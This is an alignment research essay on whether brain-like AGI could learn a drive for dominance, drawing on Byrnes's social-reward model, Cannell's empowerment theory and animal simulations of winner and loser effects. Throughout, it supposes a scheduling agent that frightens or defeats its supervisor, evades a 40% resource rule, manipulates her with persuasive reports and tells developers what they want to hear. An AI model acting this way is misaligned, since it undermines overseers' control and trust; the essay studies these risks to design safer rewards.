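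Byrnes's reason is the symbol-grounding problem, which he explains in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts*, the thirteenth post of his introductory series, last revised in March 2025. Suppose an acquaintance, Rita, makes a political remark that seems to imply that Byrnes is stupid. The remark ought to trigger an innate social reaction. But the genome can't have wired that reaction to his learned concept of Rita, just as it can't wire a mouse's escape reaction to a learned concept of a bird. Learning alone can't make the connection either, because a learning algorithm needs feedback on whether it was right, and some innate circuit has to produce that feedback. "Status" and "rank" are learned concepts too, so the same problem applies to them.

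Byrnes proposes two innate drives that would make people want to lead, one to feel liked or admired and the other to feel feared. He has several reasons to think the drive for admiration is innate. Children crave respect from a very young age, even when it gets them nothing. Byrnes would be happier to learn that Tom Hanks secretly thinks highly of him than that an obscure bureaucrat does, even if the bureaucrat could help him more. The desire seems to exist in every culture, yet its strength varies a lot from person to person, and some psychopaths seem to lack it. Byrnes would expect this pattern from an innate drive like hunger, but not from a learned trick like scratching an itch with one's fingernails, which nearly everyone picks up.

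This evidence is suggestive at best. A learned desire can outlast its usefulness, as Byrnes's habit of reaching for his phone did, so the desire in the Tom Hanks example could still be learned. The drive to feel feared is closer to a dominance reward, but Byrnes writes much less about it. He thinks it has its own circuit, probably in the hypothalamus, and he sees no use for it in making AGI safe.

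An innate circuit also needs a way to detect that another person feels admiration or fear. Byrnes's solution is the "transient empathetic simulation". Over a lifetime, one of the brain's predictors learns to signal a cringe at the thought "my stomach is getting punched". The thought "his stomach is getting punched" activates some of the same neurons, so it produces a weaker cringe signal. The Steering Subsystem has no access to the thought, but it receives the signal, which carries information about what the other person is feeling. A simple circuit can then react to that signal. In Byrnes's oversimplified version of envy, the circuit issues negative reward when a person is unhappy and receives a signal that someone else is happy.

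Extrapolating from Byrnes's envy example, one could build a dominance circuit that gives positive reward when the agent is calm and detects a signal that someone nearby is afraid of it. The scheduling agent's reward differs because it responds to a withdrawal message. With the dominance circuit, the agent could earn reward by frightening its supervisor, even if she released no machines. A rival program's withdrawal would bring no reward unless the agent also detected what it recognised as fear.

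### Four social rewards

In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* (2026), Byrnes describes four social rewards that he thinks come from one family of circuits. The rewards depend on whether a person sees someone else as a friend or an enemy, and on whether the other person is thinking about them in particular.

| | What the other person feels in general | What the other person feels while thinking about me |
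|---|---|---|
| Friend | Sympathy Reward: I like it when she is happy and dislike it when she suffers | Approval Reward: I like it when she feels good about me and dislike it when she feels bad about me |
| Enemy | Schadenfreude Reward: I like it when she suffers and dislike it when she is happy | Provocation Reward: I like it when she feels bad about me, so I want to pick fights |

Byrnes uses a single number, the friend-or-enemy parameter, that is positive for friends and negative for enemies. When it changes sign, so do the rewards. Byrnes guesses that two groups of neurons set the number and inhibit each other, much as one group of neurons is active in hunger and a neighbouring group in fullness. As far as he knows, nobody has found these neurons yet. The strength of the rewards also depends on physiological arousal, the bodily alertness a person feels when an interaction is important.

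Provocation Reward and the drive to feel feared are closest to a dominance reward. Both make another person's distress pleasant when it is about oneself. But an agent with Provocation Reward would find an enemy's anger rewarding as well as her surrender, so it might prefer a rival who keeps fighting to one who gives up. The drive to feel feared would make intimidation rewarding whether or not a contest followed.

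Approval Reward causes most of what people call status-seeking, or at least the part that aims at prestige. A person who helps a friend feels good because the friend is pleased with him, so he learns to seek credit and avoid blame. He also learns that people who like him are pleased to see him, so he wants to be liked and starts to follow the norms his friends and idols admire. Byrnes thinks that a man who brings a friend good news looks forward to her happiness, and that any rise in his standing with her is incidental. Some writers hold a slightly different view, that people do all this to gain prestige. Byrnes admits that both theories predict nearly the same behaviour.

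Byrnes places the generalization in this case inside the reward function, so merely imagining a friend's approval brings a faint version of the reward, even when no one is watching. He suspects that a typical person turns their attention to how they look from the outside perhaps 10,000 times a day, and that this is what people call pride. For example, a man whose friends like baggy jeans feels a little proud whenever he wears them.

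Approval Reward can also make people domineering. In another of Byrnes's examples, Carol admires Doris, who values honesty. If Carol gets angry at a liar called Ella, Doris will conclude that Carol cares about honesty, and Carol enjoys the thought of that. So Carol has a reason to punish Ella even though Ella has done nothing to her. Byrnes thinks she might do this without much anger. An AGI that wanted its developers' approval might attack their competitors in the same way, even if nobody had given it a reward for winning.

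Hostility could also spread through the friend-or-enemy parameter. Byrnes imagines two sisters whose parents have to choose one restaurant. Alice wants pizza. Beth argues for sushi, which makes Alice's evening worse, so Alice's brain moves Beth a little way from "friend" towards "enemy". Byrnes hasn't worked out the mechanism, but if he is right, people become enemies by getting in the way, and an agent with many ambitions will find many people in its way. A scheduling agent with this parameter could come to regard its supervisor as an enemy because she keeps asking for machines back. Defeating her would then bring innate reward, without the critic having to generalize from earlier disputes. Sympathy or gratitude could move the parameter back towards "friend". The scheduling case is an inference from the example of the sisters.

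### Cannell's view that status is a form of empowerment

Jacob Cannell, who also expects AGI to resemble the brain, rejects the idea of a special drive for admiration. In an online exchange with Byrnes, he argued that drives such as hunger and thirst are too simple and too quickly satisfied to train a brain. He thinks the brain learns mostly from curiosity, altruism and what he calls empowerment. Empowerment is a measure of how much an agent's actions affect the future, defined as the mutual information between those actions and the later state of the world.

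Suppose the scheduling agent submits one of four schedules, chosen equally often, and each leads to a different outcome. An observer who sees the outcome knows which schedule the agent submitted, so the mutual information between the two is log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If the supervisor replaces whatever the agent submits with a schedule of her own, the outcome is the same every time and the mutual information is 0. An agent that wants empowerment gains 2 bits if it can stop her from doing this, whether or not she looks frightened or says that she gives up.

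Cannell explains status with the same principle. A baby doesn't know how to control its limbs, and it learns by seeking control over them. It later discovers that its parents' beliefs strongly affect what it can do, so it tries to control those too. Status is a rough measure of influence over other people, so children learn to want it, mostly without being aware of this. Cannell says that winning a bet releases dopamine for the same reason and that this doesn't require an innate drive to win bets.

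Cannell also watched his family's young dog and cat invent a chasing game. The dog tries to tackle the cat and pin it to the ground. He thinks the cat learns to avoid being caught because a pinned cat has few options, and that the dog enjoys controlling the cat.

Byrnes's main objection to treating empowerment as the only motive is that a baby often can't know what will empower it. For example, carrying a lock pick is useful to someone who will get locked out in a city that afternoon, but a nuisance to someone who will be on a remote mountain. Newborn bats constantly flap their arms although they are too weak to fly, while newborn humans, for whom flapping is just as useless, don't. Byrnes asks how the bats would know what to practise if empowerment were their only motive. He thinks evolution gave them an innate urge to flap, and gave young animals an innate urge to play-fight before they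 have ever seen a real fight.

Cannell replies that an agent estimates empowerment from what it currently knows and doesn't need to know the distant future. He attributes the difference between bats and babies mostly to the shape of their arms. This does not fully answer the question about play-fighting. Two relaxed animals with nothing to compete for have no obvious reason to start, and the experience of being pinned explains only what they do after they have started. But Byrnes's objection is weaker for status than for flapping, because by the time children compete for status, they have seen that popular children get to choose the game.

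Byrnes and Cannell also disagree about what genetic differences in the desire for status imply. Byrnes argues that if status were only a useful means to other ends, it would be strange for genes to make some people care about it much more than others. Cannell answers that genes could set the weights a brain gives to curiosity and empowerment, and that children with more curiosity would then care less about status. Both theories therefore predict that the desire for status is partly heritable, so finding that it is heritable wouldn't favor either one.

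The disagreement matters for an AGI built without a status drive. If Byrnes is right, the AGI would not want to be admired or feared for its own sake, but it could still work out that power is useful and seek control over its supervisor as a means to some other goal. Changing that goal could remove the motive. If Cannell is right, developers will need to include something like empowerment to make an AGI capable, and the AGI will start to seek influence once it has learned how people work. Cannell warns that an AGI meant to maximize something specific might instead fall into an "extremely strong generic power-seeking attractor".

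An empowerment reward would also apply in situations where a dominance reward cannot. The 40% rule limits what the scheduling agent can do, so an empowerment reward would make removing the rule attractive from the start. But an empowerment reward gives the agent no reason to humiliate a rival that doesn't affect its options.

### Admirers who become too easy to please

Byrnes suggests that success could push a person to seek admiration from people who are harder to impress. The writer Wei Dai had asked him why people with a drive for admiration don't just form a group and admire one another all day. Byrnes answered, in part, that admiration is most rewarding when it comes from someone who seems important, and that a person seems important when dealing with her causes physiological arousal. Suppose Zoe admires a man so much that she will think he is great whatever he says. Talking to her starts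 to feel low-stakes, so his arousal falls and her admiration becomes less rewarding. He then takes her for granted and tries to impress somebody else.

To illustrate how the switch could happen, with invented numbers, suppose the man's reward is the other person's admiration for him multiplied by his arousal. At first, Zoe's admiration is 0.5 and his arousal is 1, so the reward is 0.5. Later, her admiration reaches the maximum of 1, but his arousal with her has fallen to 0.2. The reward is then only 0.2, so he has less reason than before to spend time with her. A stranger who barely likes him, with admiration of 0.3, would now give him a reward of 0.3 if his arousal with her is 1.

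If victories worked the same way, an agent would tire of rivals that always surrender and look for ones that might not. This is an extrapolation, since Byrnes applies the idea only to admiration. Unlike most routes to escalation, this one doesn't need a critic that generalizes. The learned value of beating the old rival falls because the reward itself has fallen. The agent might then find a more exciting opponent by chance, and after that it would be rewarded directly for fighting that opponent.

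An agent that moves from one rival to the next to get the same amount of reward may end up confronting its supervisor because she is the most formidable opponent left, but it need not want victory more than it did at the beginning. It could also turn from contests to some other pleasure. Byrnes adds that arousal can last for other reasons, for instance if the man is madly in love with Zoe or she is the president of the United States. The developers of an AGI could also leave out the arousal multiplier, in which case a thousandth victory would bring the same reward as the first.

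Neither Byrnes nor Cannell predicts, in these writings, that repeated victories will make an agent want ever wider domination. Byrnes's account of fading arousal explains why someone might seek higher stakes, but he doesn't claim that this desire grows with each success. In Cannell's account, power-seeking comes from a general training signal, so it doesn't require past victories. Although power gained in one contest arguably gives an agent the means to gain more in the next, Cannell's measure rises by only one bit each time the number of equally likely outcomes doubles, whether from four to eight or from four thousand to eight thousand.

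### Leaving the hostile drives out

The simplest remedy is to build an AGI without a dominance reward. Byrnes wants to leave out Schadenfreude Reward and Provocation Reward, and an easy way to do this is to fix the friend-or-enemy parameter as always positive. The AGI would then treat everyone it recognises as a person as a friend. Byrnes thinks such an AGI could still stand up to bullies, because it could act out of sympathy for the victims and a plan to help them, without wanting the bully to suffer.

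He is more worried about empathy. In his model, a brain recognises other people's feelings partly through signals it learned from its own. Someone who has often cringed gets a faint cringe signal when another person is hit. An AGI that had never felt spite would have no learned spite signal, so seeing a spiteful person could not trigger one. It might know in the abstract that the person was spiteful, but its innate circuits would get no usable information about the spite.

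One workaround is to include spite at a very low level, or only during part of training. Another is to let the AGI watch many videos of people until it forms concepts of human emotions. Programmers would then find those concepts inside the system and connect them to the reward function by hand. This would avoid giving the AGI spite of its own, but it requires interpretability methods good enough to find the right concepts, and those concepts must keep their meaning as the AGI learns.

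An AGI built without hostility or any enjoyment of defeating people could still dominate them for other reasons. Byrnes thinks an AGI with Sympathy Reward alone might strap everyone to tables and give them heroin, because it would want them to feel pleasure and have no reason to respect their other wishes. An AGI that wanted admiration could brainwash people into adoring it, then alter their brains so they could adore it more.

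Competition between developers could also undermine the remedy. Byrnes expects that a world with many AGIs would create pressure to replace generous ones with selfish and ruthlessly competitive ones. A company that loses contracts to a rival's aggressive negotiating agent may be tempted to put back the reward its safety team removed.

### A reward that can be satisfied

A less drastic option is to let the agent enjoy winning, but only up to a point. Hunger works like this. When an animal is undernourished, a group of neurons in its hypothalamus makes it feel hungry and makes food rewarding. Another group becomes active when the animal is full. Cannell calls such drives "satisficing" because they quickly saturate.

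Homeostatic reinforcement learning applies this idea to artificial agents. The programmer sets a target for some internal quantity, and the agent gets reward for moving the quantity closer to that target. Suppose the scheduling agent has a target of three recent wins, and its discomfort is the square of the distance from that target. With no wins, discomfort is 9. The first win reduces it to 4, for a reward of 5. The second win gives a reward of 3, and the third gives 1. A fourth win overshoots the target and gives a reward of −1, so an agent that has reached its target would rather let the next dispute go.

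This differs from fading arousal, which leaves the man who has tired of Zoe wanting admiration as much as ever and looking for it elsewhere. After three recent wins, the scheduling agent doesn't want a fourth from anyone.

However, the appetite for wins returns if old wins stop counting after a while. After a long peaceful period, the agent's discomfort is back at 9 and its next win is worth 5 again. A capable planner would anticipate this. It might keep a weak rival around to defeat once a week, which is harmless, or try to gain permanent control over other agents so that it never runs out of surrenders. Limiting how many wins the agent enjoys therefore doesn't limit how much power it wants in order to secure them. The mechanism can also break. Cannell mentions people with a mutation that leaves them permanently hungry, who think about food all day. A faulty counter of recent wins could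 similarly leave the scheduling agent always wanting another win.

A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* defends a related proposal by William MacAskill and Elliott Thornley to build risk-averse AIs. Such an AI would prefer a small guaranteed payment to a gamble on taking over the world. The commenter cites an example in which this reduces the payment needed for good behaviour from 2% of the universe to $1.99. Byrnes objects that the preference would also make the AI's advice worse. Suppose developers ask it how to prevent a catastrophe and pay it $500 if they like the answer. An AI that cares enough about the $500 to give up on rebellion might also care enough to tell them what they want to hear, even if the catastrophe then happens. The commenter thinks Byrnes misunderstands how such an AI would weigh catastrophes, and they did not reach agreement. Satiable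 dominance has a similar weakness, because an agent that needs only a few easy victories may seek them over the people who are easiest to beat, such as a supervisor who hates confrontation.

### Freezing what the agent has learned

If the danger is that victories keep raising the value of domination, developers could stop updating the critic before the agent has won much. Geese may offer a precedent. Between 13 and 16 hours after hatching, a gosling learns what its mother looks like and then follows her. If she is absent, it may learn to follow a boot or a box. Byrnes proposes that a learned predictor in the gosling's brain trains on whatever looks roughly like a mother during those hours, then permanently stops updating. He offers this as practice in thinking about such circuits and hasn't checked it closely against the research on geese.

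He thinks both freezing and continued updating lead to trouble in an AGI, a problem he calls the "visceral reaction updating dilemma". For example, a system might label the AGI's behaviour as good or bad, honest or dishonest. These labels would train the AGI's immediate reactions to its own plans, and those reactions would influence what it wants to do.

If the updates continue, the AGI is subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being a good one once people or machines optimize for it. The labels work in the situations the developers had in mind. But the AGI eventually invents new technologies or finds new strategies, and the labels then no longer match what the developers meant. Suppose the scheduling agent learns restraint because its reward function responds to the supervisor's approval. At first, it gets her approval by respecting her decisions. Later it starts writing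 reports so persuasive that she approves of everything, and it learns from each approval that manipulation is good.

If the updates stop, the AGI's reactions stay the same while its understanding of the world changes. Suppose the AGI has learned to dislike taking machines that belong to others. Years later, thousands of agents trade most computing capacity in short contracts every second, and it is no longer clear who owns which machines. The AGI still has the aversion, but it may no longer apply to anything that matters.

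Freezing the critic to stop dominance from spreading has the same problem. Freezing fixes a linear critic's weights, but a brain-like AGI's world model keeps learning and can change the features those weights apply to. If the agent comes to see a supervisor's consent as a kind of withdrawal, the frozen weight on "withdrawal" will make it want her consent as it once wanted a rival's retreat. Value would then spread without any update to the critic, and because the critic can no longer learn from unrewarded attempts, nothing would reduce that value again.

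Byrnes describes a related dilemma about values in general. If an AGI has no fixed values, such as a conviction that torture is bad, nobody can predict what it will want after technology changes radically. If its values are fixed, it can't make moral progress, and it may break down when the world changes. He says he spent a long time rejecting each plan because of one side of a dilemma, then rejecting its replacement because of the other.

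He tentatively chooses to keep updating, partly because human societies have always lived with changing values. He would also delay the problem by having the AGI think and give advice before anyone lets it deploy new technology, although he notes that philosophical reflection alone could change its concepts. He no longer believes that freezing makes an AGI less ruthless. He now thinks freezing by itself produces things like phobias and risk aversion, and that kindness depends on pointing the reward function at the right thing.

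### Would approval still restrain a very powerful AGI?

Since none of these remedies is complete, the AGI may also need a reward that competes with the one for dominance. Byrnes's main candidate is Approval Reward. An agent that hates to disappoint people has a reason not to defeat its supervisor, even if winning would be pleasant. But people mostly acquire such scruples among others of roughly equal strength. Byrnes went back and forth for a long time on whether they would survive in an AGI far more powerful than anyone around it, and he presents the question as an argument between an imagined pessimist and optimist.

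The pessimist argues that approval makes people cooperate only when they have comparable power and can shame one another. When Byrnes is tempted to lie, for example, he imagines someone catching him and feels ashamed. He imagines this because it is at least slightly plausible. On this view, a superintelligence could plan lies that nobody would ever detect, so it would never imagine being caught and nothing would stop it from lying.

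The optimist replies that people also care about approval they can never receive. Some try to live up to Jesus or a cartoon character. Nobody can brainwash a cartoon character into liking them, so this kind of pride gives an agent no reason to seize power. (The pessimist points out that some people write fan fiction in which their hero compliments them.)

The pessimist then argues that pride needs occasional contact with reality. People who are isolated or have unchecked power over others can become unhinged. The optimist cites Lee Kuan Yew, the former prime minister of Singapore, as someone who had plenty of power for 30 years and stayed fairly sane and humble. One leader is poor evidence, and the optimist concedes that his power was not absolute. The optimist also hopes that an AGI might have an adjustable setting that removes the need for reality checks. The pessimist doubts it because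 of the updating dilemma. Without new feedback from real people, the agent's idea of what they would approve of slowly loses its meaning.

Byrnes's other writing on approval gives the pessimist some support. Powerful people can choose their company, and Approval Reward makes them enjoy being around flatterers. The flatterers' own Approval Reward makes them especially eager to please someone important. A dominant AGI might therefore receive constant approval from people who no longer dare to criticise it, and learn to see whatever it does as admirable.

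The optimist's best reply draws on Byrnes's own honesty. Byrnes worries about being caught in a lie even when the other person wouldn't mind, yet he is hardly bothered by disagreeing with people in public when he knows it will annoy them, as long as he is confident he is right. So he mostly fears failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being. The distinction matters because a ruthless AGI that feared only detection would wait to act until it had a very good plan. Byrnes concludes that some virtues can survive extreme differences in power, but only if the AGI acquires them in the right way.

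He distinguishes two ways in which people come to take pride in something, using the example of Bob, who becomes a proud wine connoisseur. In the "person-first" version, people Bob admires love wine, and he wants their approval. In the "desire-first" version, Bob starts out enjoying wine. When he meets other enthusiasts, their enthusiasm excites him and he starts to admire them. He then imagines how he looks to them and feels proud of being a connoisseur.

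Byrnes distrusts the person-first version for AGI. If developers train an AGI to want the approval of a man named Hugh, his approval is the only thing all the rewarded occasions have in common. The AGI can learn to seem honest more easily than to be honest, so it may end up willing to lie for his approval. Byrnes would rather start from an innate dislike of confusion, which he thinks can grow into pride in finding and sharing the truth. Building an AGI on this principle is his favourite plan, but he expects it to fail and prefers it only because the alternatives look worse to him.

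The desire-first version could work just as well for winning. Byrnes doesn't discuss this, since he would leave hostile rewards out, but his account of Bob suggests what might happen if someone combined Approval Reward with a dominance reward. An agent that innately enjoys victory would find conquerors exciting and come to admire them. It would then imagine how they see it and take pride in being like them. It could feel this pride even in contests where nobody gives way. For example, after getting around the 40% rule, it could enjoy imagining how a conqueror it admires would see it. Developers would have added Approval Reward as a restraint, but it would then reward the agent for defying rules in a way the dominance reward alone could not.

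## Simulations in which animals evolve a reward for aggression

Byrnes doubts that evolution built a reward for dominance, because the genome has no obvious way to refer to something as abstract as status. A reward for an animal's own acts of aggression would be easier to build, since an innate circuit could respond to the brain's command to attack. The biologists Leimar and Bshary simulated animals with such a reward in *Reproductive skew, fighting costs and winner–loser effects in social dominance evolution* (2022). Each animal inherits the size of the reward and learns from its fights by actor-critic learning. It also inherits how strongly it generalizes, which is how much a fight with one opponent changes its behaviour towards others. Selection adjusts these traits together over thousands of generations.

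The scheduling agent has nearly the same combination of parts as the simulated animals. The main difference is that the animals compete in only one way, by fighting another member of their own species.

The animals live in groups of eight for a single breeding season, and each pair has up to ten contests. The survivors then reproduce. Part of the group's reproduction depends on rank, and the survivors share the rest equally.

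### One round of a fight

A contest has several rounds, and in each round both animals choose aggression or submission. Suppose two animals meet and their fighting abilities differ by 0.5, one standard deviation in the simulated population. Each first gets a rough impression of which is stronger. About half the variation in these impressions reflects real differences in ability, and the rest is error.

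Each animal then has a preference for aggression, l, with three parts:

l = fθ + (1 − f)θⱼ + γξ

Here θ is a general tendency that the animal has learned from all its fights, and θⱼ is a tendency it has learned towards this opponent. ξ is the animal's impression of relative strength, and γ is the weight it gives that impression. The degree of generalization, f, ranges from 0, where the animal learns about each opponent separately, to 1, where it applies everything it learns to every opponent. A preference of 0 means a 50% chance of aggression, and a preference of 5 means over 99%.

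An animal that acts aggressively gets the innate reward v. If both animals are aggressive, they fight, and each also suffers a penalty that grows with the opponent's relative strength. The penalty averages about 1 against an equal. In the example, it is about 0.61 for the stronger animal and 1.65 for the weaker one. If v is 0.82, the net reward from fighting is 0.21 for the stronger animal and −0.83 for the weaker one. If the weaker animal submits instead, the stronger one gets the full 0.82.

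The critic's estimate of the reward from meeting this opponent also has a general and a specific part. The critic updates this estimate with a simpler version of the temporal-difference rule, which leaves out the value of later situations. A positive prediction error strengthens the preference for the action the animal has just taken, and a negative one weakens it. The animals also learn by watching others fight.

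The reward v differs slightly from the scheduling agent's dominance reward. The animal gets v for acting aggressively, whether or not its opponent gives way, as if the scheduling agent were rewarded for sending a threat. An attack that meets no resistance is still the best outcome, because the animal avoids the penalty when its opponent submits.

### The reward and generalization that evolved

The first study covered 12 conditions, which differed in the share of reproduction that depended on rank (20%, 50% or 100%) and in how that share was divided. At one extreme, an animal's portion rose gradually with rank, and at the other, the top animal took the whole share. For each condition, the researchers ran at least 100 simulations of 5,000 generations, each with a population of 2,000 groups.

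In a second study, Leimar and Bshary (2022), in *Effects of local versus global competition on reproductive skew and sex differences*, used 500 groups and varied the scale of competition. Under fully local competition, a group produces the same number of offspring however its members divide them, so an animal gains when its groupmates do badly. Under fully global competition, it gains little from their failure. In half the conditions, injuries from fighting also made the animals worse parents. The averages over 100 simulations were:

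| Competition | Do injuries harm parenting? | Reward for aggression, v | Generalization, f | Learning rate for preference | Learning rate for value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global | No | 0.82 | 0.079 | 52.2 | 0.031 |
| Half local | No | 0.93 | 0.089 | 54.5 | 0.032 |
| Local | No | 0.95 | 0.253 | 22.5 | 0.032 |
| Global | Yes | 0.57 | 0.096 | 134.8 | 0.116 |
| Half local | Yes | 0.74 | 0.091 | 124.9 | 0.058 |
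| Local | Yes | 0.94 | 0.254 | 52.1 | 0.026 |

Selection favoured a positive reward for aggression, v, in every condition, but v always stayed below 1, which is roughly the penalty for fighting an equal, so these animals find fighting an equal slightly unpleasant. When v is 0.95, a fight is rewarding if the opponent is even a little weaker, but when v is 0.57, the opponent has to be weaker by more than one standard deviation. Mutations could have produced animals that enjoyed fighting everyone, but they didn't take over.

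Generalization evolved to about 0.25 under fully local competition and to less than 0.1 otherwise. If we treat the general and specific tendencies as features of the linear critic, a generalization of f gives two opponents a feature overlap of f² / (f² + (1 − f)²). The overlap is less than 1% when f is 0.08 and about 10% when f is 0.25. In the scheduling agent's worked example, even a 20% overlap was too small for the agent to try the negotiation.

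An animal's learning spreads more to strangers when it has fought many different opponents, because every fight adds to the same general tendency. If an animal has learned equally from all seven groupmates, the learned change in its response to a stranger is about 5% of the change in its response to a groupmate when f is 0.08, and about 45% when f is 0.25. These percentages are calculated from the evolved values using the textbook learning rule, and Leimar and Bshary don't report them. They suggest that how many different opponents an agent has fought matters as well as how often it has won, since an animal that beats one rival many times learns mostly about that rival.

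### Why losing changes more than winning

Biologists measure winner and loser effects by matching animals with strangers, so that an animal isn't just reacting to an opponent it remembers. Leimar and Bshary simulated such an experiment. At the end of the season, they let each survivor recover from its injuries and then matched it with a new opponent of equal ability and no experience.

Animals from the top ranks were more likely than not to win. Animals from lower ranks were more likely to lose, and this loser effect was considerably stronger than the winner effect. The former top animals were the most willing to fight hard and took the most damage in these matches. When the researchers raised f to 0.5 in one condition, without letting the other traits evolve to match, the top ranks fought more and the bottom ranks fought less. This is fairly direct evidence that generalization produces the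 winner and loser effects in the model.

The effects may be so unequal because the starting preferences already strongly favor aggression. In the second study, these preferences evolved to between 4.1 and 5.5, so an animal with no experience and no impression of its opponent is aggressive 98% to 99.6% of the time. Wins can hardly make it more aggressive. In the textbook actor-critic rule, the change in preference is also proportional to the chance that the animal would have done something else. When aggression is almost certain, even a large prediction error changes the preference only a little, which may be why the learning rates for preference are so high.

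Using the first row of the table, we can ignore generalization and impressions of strength and assume that every round of aggression produces a prediction error of either 1 or −1. Four good rounds in a row then raise the chance of aggression from 99.2% to 99.7%, while four bad rounds lower it from 99.2% to 98.7%, then 97.5%, then 91%, then 9%. The same error changes the animal's preference more when the animal is less certain to attack, so each successive loss has a larger effect and each successive win a smaller one.

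Wins still make the animal persist longer. After four good rounds, it needs about nine bad ones to give up instead of four. If the scheduling agent learned this way, winning would barely change how often it threatened people, since it would threaten nearly everyone from the start, but it would persist longer against someone who refused to back down. A study that counted only the agent's first threats would not detect this added persistence.

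The strength of the loser effect also depends on what a low-ranking animal can gain by continuing to fight. The effect was strongest when most reproduction was uncontested and the top animal got all of the rest. A weak animal then does best to stop fighting early and settle for its uncontested share, which Leimar and Bshary call an "opt-out" loser effect. Weak animals kept competing longer when every step up in rank brought some offspring.

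In *Models of winner and loser effects*, a separate set of simulations, the reverse imbalance, with strong winner effects and weak loser effects, made the group more aggressive and its hierarchy harder to form and maintain. Weak winner effects and strong loser effects made the hierarchy easier to form and kept ranks stable. A population of AGIs that learned a lot from victories and very little from defeats would be closer to the first case.

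### What stops the fighting

Most pairs of animals in the first study settled their relationship in their first contest. After a burst of fighting early in the season, they rarely fought again, because fighting harmed them.

In that study, damage from fighting makes an animal weaker and more likely to die. Each round against an equal adds one unit of damage. After 25 such rounds, an animal has lost one standard deviation of fighting ability, but its risk of death is only about 1%. A weaker animal takes more damage per round, which weakens it further, so it takes even more damage in the next round. Leimar and Bshary call this a potential "cost explosion" and suggest that it gives weak animals a reason to quit.

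The researchers then changed how fighting harmed the animals and let them evolve again. When fighting no longer weakened the animals but carried a higher risk of death per unit of damage, they generally fought more and many more of them died. When fighting had no harmful effects, selection favoured animals that refused to submit. They kept fighting, no hierarchy formed, and strong animals had no more offspring than weak ones.

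In these simulations, the case where fighting carried no penalty comes closest to unlimited escalation, but it doesn't show that each victory made the next one more attractive. The fighting continued because selection removed the reason to stop, and it would have continued even among animals that never won.

Smaller changes in penalties also had large effects. In the second study, animals fought about ten times as much under local competition without a parenting penalty as under global competition with one. Both the innate reward and generalization were higher in the more violent condition, so the difference can't come from generalization alone.

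A review by Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, explains why some real animals fight to the death. Dangerous fighting tends to evolve when an animal has little future reproduction to lose. For example, only one newly emerged honeybee queen can inherit the colony, so a queen that retreats gains nothing by surviving. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig fight more dangerously in species where fewer females are available. An AGI might be in a similar position if it expects its developers to replace it permanently after one defeat and cares about what happens after the contest.

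### Teaching opponents to give way

Injury explains why the reward for aggression stays low, but an inflated reward can be an advantage when the other animals are learning. *The evolutionary consequences of learning under competition* (McNamara, Dall and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a five-player game. In each round, everyone chooses one of two actions and gets a point for every other player who chose differently. If all five choose at random, each gets an average of 2 points a round. If one player always chooses the second action while the other four learn from their rewards, the four adjust until both actions earn them the same average score, which happens when each chooses the second action a third of the time. The player who never switches then averages 8/3, or about 2.67, points a round.

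The stubborn player does better because the others learn to do the opposite of what it consistently does. An animal that always attacks could likewise teach its neighbours to retreat, and an animal that finds aggression more rewarding than it really is will attack more consistently. The scheduling agent's rivals also learn, so if it threatens them every time, they may stop filing claims that conflict with its own.

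McNamara and colleagues let such biases evolve in several games. In one, animals either search for food or take some of what others find. When the bias affected perceived rewards, selection settled at a point where food seemed about 11% more valuable if the animal had taken it from a finder. In another game, animals fought over a resource and could overvalue the prize relative to the injury. That bias also settled at a stable level. Selection weakly favoured animals whose bias differed from the average in either direction.

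An exaggerated taste for conflict doesn't have to keep growing, even when it benefits the animals that have it. The benefit shrinks when others have it too, because an attacker needs neighbours who will back down. It also shrinks in larger groups, where one individual has less influence on what the others learn. Similarly, a dominant AGI that deals with the same few people every day would have more opportunity to train them than one that deals with millions of strangers once each.

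### Models that assume winning feeds on itself

Winner effects arise from learning in Leimar and Bshary's simulations, but other models assume them from the start. The best known of these is probably DomWorld, in which simulated animals move around, stay near their group and fight when another comes too close. *Hierarchical development of dominance through the winner-loser effect and socio-spatial structure* (van Haeringen and Hemelrijk, 2022) uses DomWorld to study how hierarchies form.

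Each agent in DomWorld has a dominance score, and its chance of winning a fight is its own score divided by the sum of both scores. The winner's score then rises by the chance it had of losing, multiplied by a number for the intensity of aggression, and the loser's score falls by the same amount. Suppose both agents start with a score of 20 and the intensity is 9, the value the researchers used to match the hierarchies of real hens. The first fight leaves the scores at 24.5 and 15.5, which raises the winner's chance of winning the next one from 50% to 61%. A second win raises it to 70%, and a third to about 77%.

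So the scores reinforce themselves, but each expected win adds less than the last. In this example, the winner also gains only what the loser loses. The researchers also set upper and lower limits on the scores, which agents often reached while the hierarchy was forming. We therefore can't tell from DomWorld whether a real winner's advantage would level off, because these limits are part of what stops the scores from rising.

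The model's agents also don't learn to like fighting. In the version that van Haeringen and Hemelrijk ran, an agent attacks anyone who enters its personal space, whatever its score. Winning makes the agent more successful but not more aggressive.

A related model, *Emergent Patterns of Social Affiliation in Primates, a Model*, adds a link from success to aggression. An agent imagines a fight before starting it, and attacks only if it wins the imagined fight. A more cautious agent has to win several imagined fights in a row. If it needs three wins and its chance of winning each is 50%, it attacks about 13% of the time. If earlier victories have raised that chance to 80%, it attacks 51% of the time, about four times as often. Those attacks can bring further wins, so the effect can compound through behaviour without any increase in how much the agent enjoys victory.

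Van Haeringen and Hemelrijk ran DomWorld without self-reinforcement to see how much it contributes to a hierarchy. They gave each agent its final score from an earlier run and kept it fixed. In 14 runs with groups of four, fights in which the previous loser of a pair beat the previous winner rose from 3.9% to 8.5% of interactions. But the share of fully linear hierarchies, in which no agent dominates another that ranks above it, fell only from 98% to 96%. Continuing self-reinforcement makes an established hierarchy more stable but isn't necessary to maintain it. The fixed scores came from runs with self-reinforcement, so the comparison doesn't show how much self-reinforcement contributed to creating the differences in score.

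*A Game-Theoretical Winner and Loser Model of Dominance Hierarchy Formation* (Kura, Broom and Kandler, 2016) assumes even stronger compounding. Each win multiplies an animal's fighting power by a constant, so with a gain of 10% per win, ten wins multiply it by about 2.6 and fifty by more than 100. Even an opponent's retreat counts as a win. Each animal chooses how strong it must be, relative to its opponent, before it will fight. A single best level of aggression evolves, and the hierarchy forms quickly. After that, fights stop because the weaker animal always retreats, though power can keep growing.

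This result depends on how the animals value power. Kura and colleagues made the payoff the logarithm of fighting power, so every win adds the same amount however powerful the animal already is. They note that if the payoff were power itself, even a tiny chance of winning enough contests to reach the top would be worth almost any risk. Similarly, in an AGI, a reward proportional to the resources it controls could make a gamble on total control attractive, while a logarithmic reward would make it much less attractive. Neither reward requires the AGI's taste for winning to change as it wins.

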